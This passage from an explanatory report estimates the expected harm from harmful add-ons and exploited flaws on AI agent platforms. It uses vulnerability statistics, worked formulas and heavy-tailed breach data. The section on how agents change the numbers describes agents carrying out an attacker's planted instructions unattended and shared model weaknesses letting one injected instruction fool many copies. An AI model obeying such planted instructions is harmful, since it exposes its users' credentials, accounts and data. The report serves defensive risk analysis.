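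The lists also miss many exploited flaws. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable computers as decoys, and attackers used 61 of its 495 flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. BetaNews' *KEV catalog missing 88 percent of exploits* reports that Miggo Security found an even larger gap for open-source software, which includes OpenClaw and many MCP servers.

Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by disclosures, arguing that disclosures rose partly because more organisations can now assign CVE numbers, and that this did not similarly affect the lists of exploited flaws. VulnCheck's history suggests that both counts rose. Its count of exploited flaws climbed from 2024, roughly when Patchstack, Wordfence and WPScan began numbering WordPress flaws in bulk. An attacked flaw can be added to a list of CVE entries only if it has a CVE number, so wider numbering can also raise the count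 of exploited flaws.

### Five hours or 80 days

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck. Of the 495 exploited flaws, attackers used 116 on or before the day of publication, 75 more within a month, 156 more within a year, and the other 148 later.

A shorter median doesn't prove that attackers have become faster, and the share of flaws that they used by publication day fell from 29% to 23%. When finders publish many more flaws, new flaws make up a larger share of those available to attackers, so the flaws attackers use will tend to be younger even if they work at the same speed.

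For heavily attacked WordPress flaws, Patchstack reports a median of five hours between the release of its own protective rule and the first attempt on a customer's site. Patchstack says it releases the rule at disclosure. The median gives more weight to flaws that drew more attacks, and it covers only the group that drew about 95% of the attacks Patchstack saw on flaws published in 2025.

Weighting by attempts makes a large difference. Suppose attackers first try three flaws after 5 hours, 3 days and 40 days, and make 900, 60 and 40 attempts on them. The ordinary median is 3 days, but the weighted median is 5 hours. In Patchstack's unweighted data, attackers tried about half of the high-impact flaws within 24 hours. This figure also counts attempts, not successful break-ins.

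Both medians can be useful. The owner of a popular plugin can use the five-hour median to judge how quickly to act once a serious flaw becomes public, while the 80-day median describes a much broader group of flaws that eventually come under attack. Most flaws have no known attacks, so neither median describes a typical flaw.

An attack soon after disclosure reaches more victims because fewer users have installed the fix. If half of the remaining users install it each week, 98% of users are still exposed after five hours, but only about one in 2,800 is after 80 days. Real users update more slowly, and some never do. Six of the ten flaws that Patchstack's customers faced most often in 2025 dated from 2023 or 2024.

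### Two formulas for expected harm

For harmful add-ons, the expected loss over a year is

harm = U × k × m × s × L

where U is the number of users, k is installs per user, m is the share of installs that are harmful, s is the share of harmful installs that succeed in causing a loss, and L is the average loss from each success.

A hypothetical platform has 10 million users who each install five add-ons a year, for a total of 50 million installs. If 0.1% of these are harmful, users make 50,000 harmful installs a year. If 20% of those succeed, they cause 10,000 losses. At $500 per loss, the expected harm is $5 million a year.

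The corresponding formula for flaws is

harm = D × e × V × a × L

Here D is the number of flaws disclosed in a year, and e is the share of them that attackers exploit. V is the average number of users exposed to each exploited flaw, a is the share of those users who are successfully attacked before they update, and L is again the average loss.

Suppose finders disclose 1,000 flaws in the same platform's add-ons, and attackers exploit 1.4% of them, or 14. If each exploited flaw exposes 50,000 users and attackers succeed against 2% of them, 14,000 users lose an average of $500 each, for a total of $7 million. If disclosures double and the forecaster keeps e at 1.4%, the estimate rises to $14 million. If the number of exploited flaws instead grows a third as fast as disclosures, the estimate rises to only about $9.3 million.

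V has to be an average over exploited flaws. Attackers prefer popular software, so using the average for all add-ons would make the estimate too low. The formula also misses attacks on flaws that never reach a public list. If one incident involves both a flaw and a harmful add-on, the forecaster must count the loss only once when adding the two results.

Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the answer more uncertain than any one of them. In the add-on example, suppose the forecaster knows the number of users but could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction about each of the other four inputs. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the result has a comparable range of a factor of nine in either direction. The $5 million estimate then ranges from about $560,000 to $45 million.

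### What happens with ten times as many users

If the invented platform grows to 100 million users, expected harm from add-ons depends mostly on how the harmful share of installs changes. The table keeps the other inputs fixed.

| Users | Harmful share of installs | Expected harm a year | Harm per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $0.50 |
| 100 million | 0.1% | $50 million | $0.50 |
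| 100 million | 0.05% | $25 million | $0.25 |
| 100 million | 0.2% | $100 million | $1.00 |

Halving the harmful share lowers each user's risk, but total harm still rises fivefold. To keep the total at $5 million, the store would have to cut the share by 90%, to 0.01%. Harmful installs from Google Play fell in 2018 while total installs grew, so this kind of improvement is possible over shorter periods.

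Harm can grow faster than the number of users because an attack costs about the same to prepare however many users the platform has. Suppose there are three possible attacks, which cost $2,000, $20,000 and $200,000 to prepare. Each would reach one user in 1,000 and earn the attacker $5 per victim. With 10 million users, each attack would bring in $50,000, so only the two cheaper ones would be profitable. With 100 million users, each would bring in $500,000, so all three would be profitable. The number of victims would rise fifteenfold, from 20,000 to 300,000, while the number of users rose tenfold.

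Some defence costs are also fixed. A store can run a better scanner over every upload for roughly the same price whether it has 10 million or 100 million users. A larger user base also attracts more people who look for flaws and report bad add-ons. Faster updates reduce the share of users that an exploited flaw can affect.

Concentrated use may reduce routine losses but make the worst ones larger. If most new users install a few well-known add-ons that many people have inspected, the harmful share of installs should fall. But an attacker who takes over one of those add-ons can then reach a large part of the platform at once. Downloads on ClawHub are already concentrated.

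### Attacks that don't pay

The fixed-cost example assumes that attackers carry out every profitable attack and no others. In 2011, Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley used similar reasoning to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. An attacker working on a large scale usually can't tell in advance which people are worth attacking, so the attack must be profitable on average across everyone the attacker tries, including people with nothing to steal.

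The condition for a profit is

p × G > c

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, G is the attacker's average gain from a success and c is the cost of each attempt.

Suppose an attacker can copy people's files but has to pay someone $10 per victim to read them. If one victim in 200 has something worth $1,000 to the attacker, the average return is $5 per victim. The attacker would lose an average of $5 per victim, and so has no reason to start. A security test on one of the users with valuable files would show a serious weakness, even though none of those users would lose anything.

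The same condition can quickly make a harmless weakness costly. If a language model can read the files for $1 a victim, the attack earns an average of $4 per victim, and losses go from zero to a large amount without any change in the software's flaws. A harmful skill might lower the cost further by having the victim's own agent search the files. A forecast based on past losses would not account for such an attack, because it had never been worth carrying out.

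However, not all attackers want money. A government spying on a dissident may spend far more than a thief would on the same target, so the condition explains the absence of mass theft better than the absence of espionage.

### When a few events dominate

The formulas give averages, and an average can be misleading when a few events cause most of the loss. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, found such a pattern in the number of people's records that organisations lost in each data breach. According to *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021), their data covered 956 incidents in the United States from 2000 to 2008. For large breaches, the chance of losing at least V records followed a power law:

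Pr(loss ≥ V) is proportional to 1/V^b, with b = 0.7 ± 0.1

With b at 0.7, breaches of at least ten million records are about a fifth as common as breaches of at least one million. Because the number of breaches falls more slowly than their size grows, each tenfold size range adds more records to the total than the range below it. The table applies this to 1,000 invented incidents, each with at least 1,000 records.

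| Records lost in the incident | Number of incidents | Records lost in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 800 | 2.3 million |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 160 | 4.6 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 32 | 9.2 million |
| 1 million to 10 million | 6 | 18 million |

The remaining two incidents each involve more than 10 million records. Together they add at least 20 million, more than any row in the table.

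When b is below 1, the formula gives an infinite average loss unless something limits the largest loss. Total losses also grow faster than time, roughly as t^(1/b), because a longer period is more likely to include an enormous loss. If b is about 0.7, doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.7, even if incidents are no more frequent.

Larger organisations could also suffer disproportionately large breaches. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible loss grew as S^1.3, where S is the organisation's size, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about 20 times as many records. We don't know whether large agent platforms would follow the same rule, but if they did, it would be another reason for losses to grow faster than the number of users.

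Researchers disagree about whether breaches have been getting worse. Maillart and Sornette found strong growth up to July 2006 and then a steadier period. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted statistical models to a popular public data set and found that breaches were no more frequent than a decade earlier and in general no larger, according to Berkeley Lab's *Is Your Digital Information More at Risk Today than 10 Years Ago?* But *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) used data from 2000 to 2015 to forecast that the largest possible breach, then about 200 million records, would grow by half within five years.

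The studies conflict less than they seem to. Edwards and colleagues studied a decade that came after most of the early growth, and they asked whether the underlying pattern had changed. A power law can produce record-breaking totals without such a change. The largest possible breach can also grow while the typical breach stays the same size. All three studies count records rather than money, and the cost of a lost record varies widely.

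A forecaster can therefore observe an agent platform for years and still underestimate its expected harm. Suppose users of the invented platform lose $5 million a year to ordinary harmful add-ons. Each year there is also a 1% chance that someone takes over the most popular add-on and steals $500 from each of four million users. Those losses would total $2 billion, so the risk adds $20 million to the expected annual harm, bringing it to $25 million. There is about a 90% chance that ten years pass without a takeover, and a forecaster who averaged the losses from those years would estimate only $5 million a year.

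### What agent users have lost so far

Tencent reports, without giving sources, that ClawHavoc stole $2.3 million and that its skills were installed 247,693 times. That comes to about $9 per install. The worked example above assumes $100, with one in five harmful installs costing the victim $500. The loss per install by an ordinary user was probably higher than $9, because scanners and researchers also downloaded the skills.

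Even less is known about losses in the other cases. Zenity has no victim count for the Paperclip copies, and the emails that postmark-mcp copied might contain anything from casual messages to password-reset links.

VulnCheck also found evidence of harm through flaws. It watched attackers break into its decoys through two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. The attackers collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to move on to other machines. CISA had listed neither flaw. The attacks show the attackers' aims, but because the targets were decoys, they don't measure real victims' losses.

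### How agents change the numbers

Agents often hold credentials for email, cloud services and paid models, so a single successful attack can open several accounts. This raises L, the average loss. Model keys also give attackers something new to steal, because they can use a stolen key to run AI work at the owner's expense until the owner notices the bill.

Agents can also act unattended. ClawHavoc relied on people to install the malware, and some would have become suspicious, but an agent could follow the Paperclip attacker's instructions by itself. Removing the human step should raise s, the share of harmful installs that succeed, although an agent may refuse an instruction that a careless person would follow. An unattended agent can also keep sending out data for days, which raises L further.

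The third change is that many agents use the same few models. An instruction that fools one copy of a model is likely to fool others, so attacks will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worked example, 50,000 harmful installs each have a 20% chance of causing a loss. If the outcomes are independent, there will be about 10,000 losses a year, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than 200. If one shared weakness determines every outcome, there is a 20% chance of 50,000 losses and an 80% chance of none.

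The expected harm is $5 million in both cases, but in the second a bad year costs $25 million. An insurer that covered many users to spread its risk would get claims from all of them in the same year. The effect should be weaker in practice, because agents have different tools, permissions and instructions even when they share a model.

### Which loss data are missing

Researchers could estimate U and k from a platform's own records of active users and installs and, with more difficulty, m from scans and removal records. There is hardly any public data on s or L for agent add-ons, because stores record installations but the losses happen elsewhere.

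Someone who installs a harmful skill in March and loses money from a bank account in June has little reason to connect the two, particularly if the skill still does its job. A company that does find the cause may prefer to keep it private. Investigators can sometimes add up cryptocurrency thefts because the payments are recorded publicly. The cost of changing passwords, rebuilding machines and checking what an agent sent out leaves no such record, so cryptocurrency theft looks like a larger share of the harm than it is.

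Researchers could collect the missing figures by asking a random sample of people who installed a known harmful add-on what happened next. Stores would have to keep enough information to contact these people, and the sample would need to include those who lost nothing. Studying only people who reported a theft would give an estimate of L but not of s, which is needed to convert the number of harmful installs into a number of victims.
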